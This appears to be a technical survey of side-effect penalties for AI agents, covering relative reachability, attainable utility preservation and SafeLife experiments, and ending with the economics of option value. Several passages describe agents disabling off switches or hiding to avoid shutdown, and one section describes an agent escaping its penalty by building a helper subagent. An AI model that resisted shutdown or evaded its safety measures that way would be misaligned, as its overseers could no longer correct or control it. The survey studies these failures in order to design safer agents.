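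In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) penalize losses in the ability to complete possible future tasks. They propose a simpler remedy for offsetting: keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it would lose that reward by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other side effects. Some tasks also have no distinct completed state. Finally, the agent gains a reason to avoid being shut down, because its reward continues for as long as it runs.

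The stepwise inaction baseline compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action. The penalty for each action applies only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. This baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing then, so the agent never receives a penalty.

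To correct this, Krakovna and colleagues simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the current state and once from the baseline. They then replace each reachability R(s; x) in the penalty with a weighted average along the simulated run:

(1 − γ)[R(s₀; x) + γR(s₁; x) + γ²R(s₂; x) + …],

where s₀ is the state in which the simulation starts and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. If the vase breaks after two steps and γ is 0.9, the loss of the intact vase counts at about 81% of its full size.

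The simulations solve the belt problem but not the door problem. The agent receives a penalty for the vase that the wind would knock over as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it. Simulations in which the agent freezes can also misjudge an action that is safe only with a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the simulated agent takes off but can't prepare to land.

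Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is safe, but a driver who does nothing on a winding road crashes. An agent driving there would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline is worse. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but note that it is hard to define one that suits every task.

People's reactions to the agent also make the choice of baseline harder. A comment in the discussion of *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* suggests that the stepwise baseline may avoid offsetting but encourage the agent to cause its effects through humans, while the plain inaction baseline may avoid that incentive but not offsetting. The stepwise baseline is still used, for example in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), where the penalty likewise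 counts only losses.

### Tests in small gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of penalty and baseline in small grid worlds, each exposing one of these faults. In Sushi, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In Vase, it earns a reward for saving the vase and then has time to put it back. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it, while a slightly longer route pushes it to the side.

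The agent trained with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. They measured performance by a score hidden from the agent, with 1 for the desired behavior and 0 for the bad one, averaged over 20 runs. The table gives the results for the discounted penalties, with relative reachability counting only losses.

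| Penalty and baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, starting state | good | good | bad |
| Unreachability, inaction | good | bad | bad |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | bad |
| Relative reachability, starting state | bad | good | good |
| Relative reachability, inaction | good | bad | good |
| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | good | good | good |

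Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three worlds. An undiscounted version with the plain inaction baseline also did well, because it does not penalize reversible changes. A related penalty based on auxiliary goals had similar results.

The unreachability penalty failed in Box with every baseline. After pushing the box to the side, the agent could push it back, but would then be standing on the other side of it. The exact earlier state was therefore unreachable, and the penalty was 1, whether or not the box could be pushed back. The penalty's success in Sushi with the starting-state baseline was partly accidental. The agent could never return to the starting state, so its penalty was the same whatever it did, and it had no reason to touch the dish.

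An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so these two worlds mostly showed faults that the penalties could cause. The agent without a penalty scored 0 only in Box, where relative reachability raised the score to close to 1.

A fourth world had an off switch that would end the episode before the agent reached its goal unless the agent disabled it. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty counted gains as well. However, counting gains also discourages the agent from improving anything. The researchers have no result for their stepwise version in this world because their implementation assumed that nothing happens by chance. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports that the team behind the penalty over auxiliary goals separately ran a similar comparison, with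 mostly matching results.

This is early evidence that the faults are real and that a suitable combination can avoid them. It is weaker evidence that a designer could find that combination in practice, because the researchers chose each weight using the hidden score, which reflects what the designer really wants. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe the worlds as a proof of concept and don't claim that avoiding these faults is a complete solution.

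The exact penalty also becomes impractical in larger worlds because it depends on how reachable each state is from every other. With a million states, that means computing about a trillion values. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead, with the agent learning a policy for reaching each one.

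## Penalizing changes in attainable value

Relative reachability measures an agent's abilities by the states it can reach. Another way to measure them is by how well the agent could still achieve various goals, which can be of any kind, such as keeping a factory floor clean. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls its version of this idea attainable utility preservation (AUP).

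Turner and colleagues observe that designers rarely get a reward function right at the first attempt, so they write one, watch what the agent does, and correct it. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, a correction solves the problem, but if it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct goal, which nobody has written down yet. Turner and colleagues try to achieve this by preserving the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals.

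### The penalty in the field and the pit

The designer chooses some auxiliary reward functions and names one action, ∅, that does nothing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest expected return the agent could get for auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only i. The penalty and the agent's new reward are

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s),

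where R is the reward for the task and λ is a weight. Scale(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), which makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Each Qᵢ assumes that the agent could switch to the best policy for goal i at its next step, so the penalty follows the ability reading.

In the running example, suppose "be home" is the only auxiliary goal and ∅ means staying put, and leave out the scale for now. The auxiliary value of an action is then 0.9 times the discounted reachability of home from the state it leads to. In the field, staying has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and going back has a value of 0.9. Jumping has a value of 0 in world 1 and 0.81 in world 2, where the pit has a ladder and is therefore one step from home, like the field.

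| Action | Penalty in world 1 | Penalty in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| walk from home to the field | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| go back from the field to home | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| jump into the pit | 0.81 | 0 |
| climb | 0 | 0.09 |

An agent that walks to the field, jumps and stays in the pit gets a total of 8.1 − 0.819λ in world 1 and 8.1 − 0.09λ in world 2. Once it is in the field, jumping in world 1 adds 9 − 0.81λ. Any weight λ between about 11 and 90 therefore keeps the agent out of the pit in world 1, which has no ladder, and lets it use the pit in world 2. As with relative reachability, a single rule works in both worlds because the penalty depends on the transition function.

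### Why gains cost something too

Going back home has a penalty of 0.09 even though it makes the auxiliary goal easier to attain. Nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do the right thing, but Turner and colleagues penalize gains because the designers must also be able to correct the agent. Suppose an agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. It could avoid this by hiding in the factory. Compared with being shut down, hiding increases its ability to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on all changes discourages hiding, whereas a penalty on losses alone would not.

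The one-step formula can still underestimate such a gain. In one example from the paper, the agent has two steps in which to disable its off switch, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so the formula gives a penalty of only 1 for disabling it at the first. Comparing with actual shutdown instead gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 for the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments. Simulating several steps of inaction after each action corrects this, as it does for delayed harm in relative reachability.

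Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. In the first three, the agent should reach its goal without pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, or disabling an off switch, respectively. In the fourth, it should rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and in the fifth, it should not stop a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary rewards were 30 random functions of the state, and λ was 0.67. All agents except the standard one and the one labeled "no model" planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

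| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with inaction since the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Relative reachability (losses only, inaction since the start) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
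| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it also penalized gains and used the stepwise baseline. The results are therefore better evidence for these two choices than for measuring ability by goals instead of states. Using goals still has a practical advantage, because the agent needs one value function per auxiliary goal rather than a value for every pair of states.

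### SafeLife

*Conway's Game of Life* is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turned it into a test for side effects and concluded that penalties like AUP needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then applied AUP to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife has billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier grid worlds.

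The agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. It earns reward for building gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which don't affect the reward. A separate score measures how much the green cells at the end of each episode differ from how they would have been without the agent. A score of 0 is perfect, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

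Random auxiliary rewards over so many states would have been too hard to learn, so the agent learned one from its own observations:

1. For 100,000 steps it acted at random. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learned the values attainable for this reward.
3. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. The second network no longer changed, and λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

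The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. For each kind of task, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels and averaged the results of several runs on each set.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build gray cells (easy) | 28% | higher |
| Build gray cells among more green ones | 63% | lower |
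| Build gray cells while new yellow cells keep appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

An agent penalized for every cell that differed from its initial state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. It caused fewer side effects partly because little changes by itself in those tasks, so this cruder penalty nearly measures the side-effect score directly. When yellow cells kept appearing, this agent wandered around and usually earned no reward.

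AUP sometimes earned more reward than PPO, which is surprising because a penalty normally makes a task harder. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, but they did not establish this.

The improvement also varies a lot with the levels. When the researchers repeated the easy building task on other levels to try different settings, AUP with its standard settings caused just over half the side effects of PPO and earned 98% as much reward. They tuned the settings only on this task and tested agents on their training levels. In a further test with a new level in every episode, even the worst version of AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO.

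### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues give a different reason for caring about side effects, which is that we may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterward. An agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room can't later put flowers in it. Their future-task method therefore adds a reward for being able to do possible later tasks. In a state s where the current task hasn't ended, the extra reward is

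β(1 − γ) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s),

where β is a weight, F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and 1 − γ is the probability that the current task ends at this step. Each later task is to reach a particular state, so Vᵢ(s) is the discounted reachability of that state. If home is the only possible later task, the agent simply gets a reward for being able to return.

The basic version gives the agent a reason to interfere, as in the sushi restaurant. With γ = 0.9 and no other reward, the agent takes the dish if later tasks that need the food are more than a tenth as likely as tasks that need the empty plate.

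To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add a baseline policy, such as doing nothing from the start. They imagine a reference agent in the state this policy would have led to by now, and replace Vᵢ with

E[γ^max(N, N′)],

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the real agent and the reference agent need to complete task i. The real agent gets no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues prove that when nothing happens by chance, an agent with no other reward can then do no better than follow the baseline policy. In this case the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It is less clear what to do about chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, the agent should be compared with what would have happened on this particular visit, which only a simulator can reveal.

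The following table gives the average number of unwanted acts per episode. Sushi tests whether the agent interferes with a dish on a conveyor belt. In the two coin worlds, collecting coins is irreversible, and the agent might wedge the boxes in its way against walls.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 coins | 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
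| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, learned | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, learned | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return did not work in any task that required an irreversible step, for the same reason that the unreachability penalty failed. The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins, so the researchers could test only the learned version there.

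The researchers chose the largest β with which the agent still completed its task. This rule works when the task can be done safely, but it fails in world 1 of the running example, where the only reward is in the pit. If all three states are equally likely later goals and the baseline is staying at home, the agent jumps in world 1 for any β below about 16 and in world 2 for any β below about 149. Of the weights the researchers tried for their exact agents, the rule would give β = 10 in world 1, and the agent would jump into the pit.

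### Goals that miss what matters

A penalty on auxiliary goals protects only the abilities those goals depend on. If "be in the pit" were the only auxiliary goal in the running example, the jump would have a penalty of 0.09 with or without the ladder.

Turner and his coauthors reply that goals are connected. Breaking a machine interferes with every goal that involves it, so it will often affect a randomly chosen goal too. In the small worlds, five random goals were enough, although none of them described the side effects. In SafeLife, one was enough, but using four or eight gave worse results, which surprised the researchers.

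A result in the SafeLife paper shows which half of this argument is certain. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the values attainable from them for any reward between 0 and 1 per step differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

For the field and the pit in world 2, k is 2 and the limit is 1.9. In world 1 there is no way back, and the difference can be as large as 10. A move that is easy to undo therefore never has a large penalty, whatever the auxiliary goals are. Whether an irreversible move has a large penalty depends on the goals. Random goals are likely to produce a large penalty for a disaster that affects almost everything, but they may not for the loss of one particular document.

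Lindner and colleagues object that the size of a change doesn't show whether it is bad. In their example, an agent runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more, but harmless, waste. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the agent shuts the plant down if the weight is high and can still choose the toxic reaction if it is low. The same kind of penalty would discourage the agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. AUP's designer can choose auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, but then she has to specify those values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

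Their other main objection is that the penalty can discourage the agent from acting at all in environments where small causes have large effects. If every movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a very different future from doing nothing. The problem is worse for agents that predict better, because they foresee more of the differences. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of two exact futures. Results from SafeLife partly answer the objection, since the AUP agent still did its tasks there despite the chaotic patterns. But with much higher penalty weights, it stopped moving entirely.

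### Building a helper

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can undermine penalties such as AUP by building a subagent, a helper that works for the same goal. AUP penalizes changes in what the agent itself could attain. Suppose an agent in the field builds a machine that collects the reward in the pit. The agent is still one step from home, so its penalty is zero however powerful the machine becomes. If the machine's work would make the agent more capable, the machine can restrict the agent by the same amount to keep the penalty at zero.

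One reply is that building the helper can itself be penalized. Suppose the penalty compares two simulated futures, one in which the agent builds the helper and one in which it doesn't, and the agent does nothing more in either. The helper keeps working in the first future and doesn't exist in the second, so an auxiliary goal of reaching any state except the one before the helper existed would have different values in the two. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong answers that this requires a general way to identify subagents, which he thinks may be impossible. He adds that the penalty for building the helper must be larger than the penalty for not building it, and that the penalty is zero once the helper exists.

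His first point seems too strong, because the designer needs to recognize only the earlier state, not the helper. The second is harder to answer. The agent is penalized once for building the helper and can then collect reward without further penalty for as long as it runs.

The argument is more damaging to AUP's limit on gains than to a requirement to keep home reachable. A helper can gain power on the agent's behalf, but an agent at the bottom of a pit is stuck unless the helper can get it out, and if the helper can, home is still reachable. The experiments don't test the argument because none of their agents could build a helper, though a software agent that can start other programs could.

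### What a large reward can buy

With the scale included, losing every auxiliary ability reduces the agent's reward by exactly λ, because the penalty then equals the scale. In world 1, an agent in the field therefore jumps if λ is below 9. In the small grid worlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. Agents with λ above 1 therefore never finished the task.

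In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the agent pursues its own objective only among the actions that the constraint allows, so it does not trade protection against reward. AUP and the future-task method instead include protection as a term in the reward. The paper contrasts its approach with an earlier method by Saisubramanian and others, which gives the task priority and reduces side effects only as far as it can without exceeding a fixed loss in performance.

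Recent work on language models mostly uses signals other than attainable value. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps AUP's comparison with a cautious default but accepts scores from any evaluator, even if they don't measure what remains possible after an action. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes related work that includes a guard that blocks tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Under this standard, a provider can label a tool as destructive, but the label is only advisory.

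### Estimates of untried actions

The agent has to learn the attainable values, and it knows least about actions it has never tried, such as the jump. It may discover that its estimate for the jump was wrong only after jumping. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an AUP agent can make serious mistakes during training. They propose learning the auxiliary values at the same time as the task, so that the estimates keep improving as the agent reaches new places.

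The future-task experiments give some idea of how much wrong estimates weaken the method. With exact values and a baseline, the agent caused no side effects in the vase and box worlds or with two coins. With learned values, it caused 0.12, 0.22 and 0.53 per episode, respectively, still far fewer than without the method. These agents could practice for tens of thousands of episodes in worlds that reset each time, which an agent facing a real pit can't do.

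### When the penalty enforces AG EF home

Under some conditions, the AUP penalty does guarantee that an agent that starts with a way home always keeps one. Suppose that "be home" is the only auxiliary goal, the agent knows its exact value, actions have no chance outcomes, and doing nothing leaves the state unchanged. Let each step's task reward be between 0 and r, and let d be the largest number of steps that any state with a way home is from home. Without the scale, an optimal agent never loses its way home if

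λ > r / ((1 − γ)γ^(d+1)).

An action that makes home unreachable has a penalty of at least λγ^(d+1), and the agent's total discounted task reward is at most r/(1 − γ). If λγ^(d+1) > r/(1 − γ), doing nothing forever is better than taking such an action. In world 1, r and d are both 1, so any λ above about 12.3 is enough.

The condition becomes impractical when home may be far away. If d is 50, λ has to be above about 2,150. The penalty for one step away from home is then about 194, but no policy can earn more than 10 in reward, so the agent stays where it is. With an auxiliary discount factor of 0.999, a λ of about 10.6 is enough, and the penalty for a step away from home is only about 0.01.

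In a stochastic environment, the penalty can miss a risk of getting stranded because a possible gain in attainable value can cancel a possible loss. Suppose the auxiliary discount factor is 0.9 and an agent is seven steps from home, so the discounted reachability of home is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. The agent could take a gamble that lands it at home with probability 0.48 and otherwise drops it into a pit it can't leave. The auxiliary value hardly changes, so the gamble gets almost no penalty, even though the agent could have walked home safely. With an auxiliary discount factor close to 1, the penalty for the gamble is about half of λ. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for a small risk of getting stranded, so a fixed λ doesn't enforce AG EF home in every stochastic environment.

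The penalty can even work against the requirement if doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the field in world 1 slopes so steeply that an agent that stays there slides into the pit. Sliding has no penalty, because it is what happens when the agent does nothing. Going back home has a penalty of 0.9λ, because it preserves an ability the agent would otherwise have lost.

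## Option value: when keeping a choice open is worth its cost

The designer has to choose the weight of a penalty on lost abilities. Economists have a way to calculate what an open choice is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible developments, such as building on wild land, whose consequences the planner will know more about later. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered the ring road around Paris, which threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

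### A project worth waiting for

Suppose an irreversible project will yield either +20 or −12, with equal probability. Building it at once is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 12 = 4 on average. Waiting one period lowers the payoff by 1 in either case but reveals what the project would yield. The planner can then build only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 on average.

If waiting revealed nothing, the planner would face the same gamble one period later and be 1 poorer, so waiting would be worth 3. The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which is 9 − 3 = 6. If B is the project's payoff, this is

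E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0) = 10 − 4 = 6.

The cost of waiting cancels out. What remains is the loss of 12 that the planner avoids half the time. The result is never negative, because she can always ignore what she learns. (Economists say "quasi" because "option value" was already the name of a premium connected with risk aversion. The planner here cares only about averages.)

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this amount as a shadow tax on development. A planner who ignores that she will learn something values building at 4 and waiting at 3, so she builds. If she subtracts the tax of 6 from the value of building, she compares −2 with 3 and correctly waits.

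Fisher and Hanemann wrote the note to correct an earlier article, which had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. The net benefit can be negative even when quasi-option value is positive. If waiting costs 7, it is worth only 10 − 7 = 3, so the planner should build at once, although the quasi-option value is still 6. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible act can be justified. They wrote, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, that irreversibility reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way."

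The value of waiting already includes quasi-option value. A planner who calculates that waiting is worth 9 and then adds a quasi-option value of 6 counts that 6 twice.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the whole decision. With the report, the planner's best choice is worth 9. Without it, her best choice is to build at once, which is worth 4, so the report is worth 5 to her. The quasi-option value is 6 because it assumes that she waits with or without the report. For an all-or-nothing project, quasi-option value is never less than the value of the information. If waiting costs 7, the report is worth nothing to her, since she would build at once instead of waiting for it. Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changes when the planner can choose any level of development.

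### If nothing will be learned

According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, a delay is justified only if there is an opportunity to learn more, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. If no report will ever come, the planner should build now, because that is worth 4, which is more than 3 and more than the 0 she gets from never building.

If home is the set of states in which the land is undeveloped, AG EF home would still forbid the project, even after a report that the payoff will be +20. The formula doesn't depend on the expected payoff or the prospect of learning.

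Sometimes an irreversible act is the only way to learn. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. This strengthens the case for some development. Suppose the planner can build a fifth of the project first, with a fifth of the payoff, and the result shows how the rest will turn out. She finishes the project in the good case and stops in the bad one, so on average she gets 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2.4 = 8.8, before any cost of delay. A strict ban on irreversible steps would also rule out this trial.

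The necessary size of the trial depends on how much information each part of the development provides. Fisher and Hanemann also doubt that such cases are typical in conservation. Research on the medicinal properties of plants, for example, doesn't require clearing the land where they grow.

### When more information favors using up options

Learning always favors more flexible decisions in all-or-nothing choices, but not in every choice about how much flexibility to keep. Summaries of Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result, such as the one in *Option Value and Flexibility*, often leave out this limit. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition that separates the cases where learning favors flexibility from those where it does not.

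In his model, an agent chooses an amount x₁, receives a message about an uncertain quantity, and then makes a second choice. One source of messages is more informative than another if nobody, whatever their goals, would do worse with it. Let J(x₁, ξ) be the highest expected utility the agent can get after choosing x₁ if the message leaves it with beliefs ξ. Epstein looks at the marginal value of x₁, which is how fast J rises as x₁ rises, and how it varies with ξ:

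- If the marginal value is convex in the beliefs, more information leads the agent to choose a larger x₁, or the same one.
- If it is concave, more information leads to a smaller x₁, or the same one.
- If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the probabilities.

Better information spreads out the beliefs the agent may end up with, which raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

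In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Here x₁ is the amount of farmland she leaves. Leaving another acre unpaved is worth something extra only if she will later want to keep it, since otherwise she can pave it then. The marginal value of farmland is therefore the larger of zero and a linear function of her beliefs, so it is convex in those beliefs. As a result, she paves less now if she expects to know more later. The information matters only if it could change what she does with the last acre. If two messages would both lead her to keep all the remaining farmland, being unable to tell them apart doesn't change how much she paves now.

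With saving, by contrast, expecting to learn more later can lead a person to keep fewer options open. Epstein considers a person who divides her wealth among three periods and will learn something about the return on her investments before the second. Saving keeps her options open because she can never get back what she has spent. Information makes it more useful to have money left in the second period, but it also means she will manage that money better, so she can afford to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value to her. The prospect of more information makes her save less if this measure is above 1 and more if it is below 1, and makes no difference if it is exactly 1.

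Expecting to learn more can have a small effect on how much a person saves. Suppose a saver weighs three periods equally. Her savings keep their value until the second period, and whatever she then invests is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. With relative risk aversion of 2, she saves 71.1% of her wealth in the first period if she will learn nothing, and 70.3% if she will learn the return before investing. With relative risk aversion of 0.5, she saves 71.9% if she will learn nothing and 73.8% if she will learn the return.

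Later work found that the usual result holds more widely than Epstein's examples might suggest. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. But the result fails for people who are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. *Precautionary Effect and Variations of the Value of Information* gives a general sufficient condition that covers many of the earlier ones and applies it to a model of climate change.

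For an agent that must keep home reachable, jumping into a pit with no ladder is an all-or-nothing choice. If the agent will learn the same things whether or not it jumps, expecting to learn more never makes jumping more attractive. Deciding how much fuel to burn today is more like deciding how much money to save, so an agent that expects better information tomorrow may reasonably keep a smaller reserve.

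### Larger menus and future tastes

People also like to keep options open when they aren't waiting for any particular information. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences over menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later choose one. Someone who knows what she will want cares only about the best item on a menu, so she values two menus combined no more than the better of the two. If she is unsure what she will want, she may strictly prefer the combined menu to either one.

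Kreps assumes a finite number of options and a complete, consistent ranking of menus. He adds two conditions:

- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains.
- If adding certain options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger menu that contains it doesn't improve that one either.

He proves that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a finite set S of possible future tastes, and a utility U(z, s) of option z under taste s, such that the value of each menu M is

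V(M) = Σ over s in S of [max over z in M of U(z, s)].

The person behaves as if she will discover her taste and then pick the best option for it. Suppose she may come to want either the pit, with a utility of 10, or home, with a utility of 4, and whichever place she doesn't want has a utility of 0. Summed over both tastes, the menu {pit} is worth 10, {home} is worth 4, and {home, pit} is worth 14. Her ranking of menus doesn't show how likely she thinks each taste is, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect as doubling its utilities.

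The theorem also applies to an agent in a deterministic world if we treat the states it can still reach as its menu. Under the instruction about home, a menu that contains home is better than one that doesn't, and no other difference between menus matters. This ranking meets both of Kreps's conditions and needs only one taste, because it is the ranking of a person who is certain she will want to go home. Undiscounted relative reachability, which counts every lost state equally, corresponds to a person who will want to be in one particular state and thinks each state is equally likely to be the one.

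Some reachability requirements violate the second condition. Suppose a robot must be able to reach both a charger and a depot, and losing either is as bad as losing both. Gaining access to the charger is then no improvement if the robot can reach neither place, but a great improvement if it can already reach the depot. Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that any ranking in which larger menus are never worse can still be represented as extreme pessimism about future tastes. In this example, the designer assumes that she will need whichever of the two places the robot can't reach.

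The theorem shows how to represent such preferences, but it doesn't prove that the person is uncertain about her tastes. She may simply value having a choice.

### Does expected utility make the requirement unnecessary?

If an agent wants to keep options open only because it is uncertain what it will want later, a separate rule for keeping them open may be unnecessary. An agent that maximizes expected utility values each state by working backward from its later choices. That value already includes what the agent could do from the state after learning more, so an action that destroys a valuable option has a lower value. Adding a constraint cannot raise the maximum expected utility, so by the agent's own estimates, a rule that home must stay reachable either makes no difference or forbids something worth doing.

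In the running example, suppose the pit gives the same reward at every step, either +2 or −1.2 with equal probability, so staying there forever is worth 20 or −12. An agent in the field learns which reward it is at its next step if it waits, or on landing if it jumps.

| Choice in the field | Value in world 1 (no ladder) | Value in world 2 (ladder) |
|---|---|---|
| Jump now, and climb out if the pit is bad and has a ladder | 3.6 | 8.46 |
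| Wait one step, and jump only if the pit is good | 8.1 | 8.1 |

In world 1 the agent waits because the jump is irreversible and might turn out badly. It does this without being told to keep home reachable. In world 2 it jumps at once, because if the pit is bad it loses only 1.2 for the step in which it climbs out.

This depends on several assumptions, and the most basic is that the agent represents the uncertainty. Most reinforcement learning agents treat their reward function as certain. If the designer isn't sure which reward is right and gives the agent the average, 0.4 per step, the agent will jump immediately in world 1 for an expected value of 3.6. Henry identified this mistake. The agent doesn't wait because it treats the pit's value as already known.

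The agent must also foresee that it will learn. If it has the right probabilities but doesn't know that a report may come, it values waiting in the original project at 3 and builds. If it expects a report with probability q, waiting is worth 3 + 6q, which is more than 4 when q is above 1/6. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, compare the future tastes implied by a person's choice of menus with those implied by what she later picks from them. They characterize the case where the two match, so that she correctly anticipates her own choices. When they don't match, she may make sacrifices to keep options she will never use, or give up ones she will want.

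Sometimes an agent learns of possibilities it hadn't thought of. Nehring (1999) interprets a preference for flexibility as uncertainty about future preferences that reflects "anticipated unforeseen contingencies". A person can expect surprises without being able to list them, and may keep some money in reserve for that reason. An agent could likewise keep options open if its model included a general allowance for surprises, but someone would have to decide how large to make it.

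Finally, the options must be valuable to the agent itself, because expected utility values each option by the agent's own utility function. A robot's owner may later want it back at the depot, but if the robot earns reward only for work across town, keeping that option open has no value to it. The robot could understand the owner's uncertainty perfectly and still jump into a pit with no ladder. To correct this, the designer would have to make the robot's utility depend on what the owner turns out to want.

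The argument is convincing for an agent that has the right goal, is properly uncertain about it and knows how it will learn more. Such an agent wouldn't need AG EF home, but a designer might still require it because she doubts that she has built one. The requirement protects against errors about what is valuable and what the agent will learn, but not against errors about the world. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the pit has a ladder will make the same mistake with or without the requirement.

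### A prohibition, a fixed price and a derived price

A designer can forbid the agent from losing an option, penalize the loss by a fixed amount, or base the penalty on what the agent may learn. The table shows each approach applied to an agent that would otherwise ignore the prospect of learning. The fixed penalty is 6 for any irreversible act, and the penalty based on learning is the quasi-option value.

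| Situation | Best choice | Prohibition | Fixed price of 6 | Derived price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report will come after one period | wait for it | never build | don't build before the report | 6: wait for it |
| No report will ever come | build now | never build | never build | 0: build now |
| The report has come and is good | build now | never build | build now | 0: build now |
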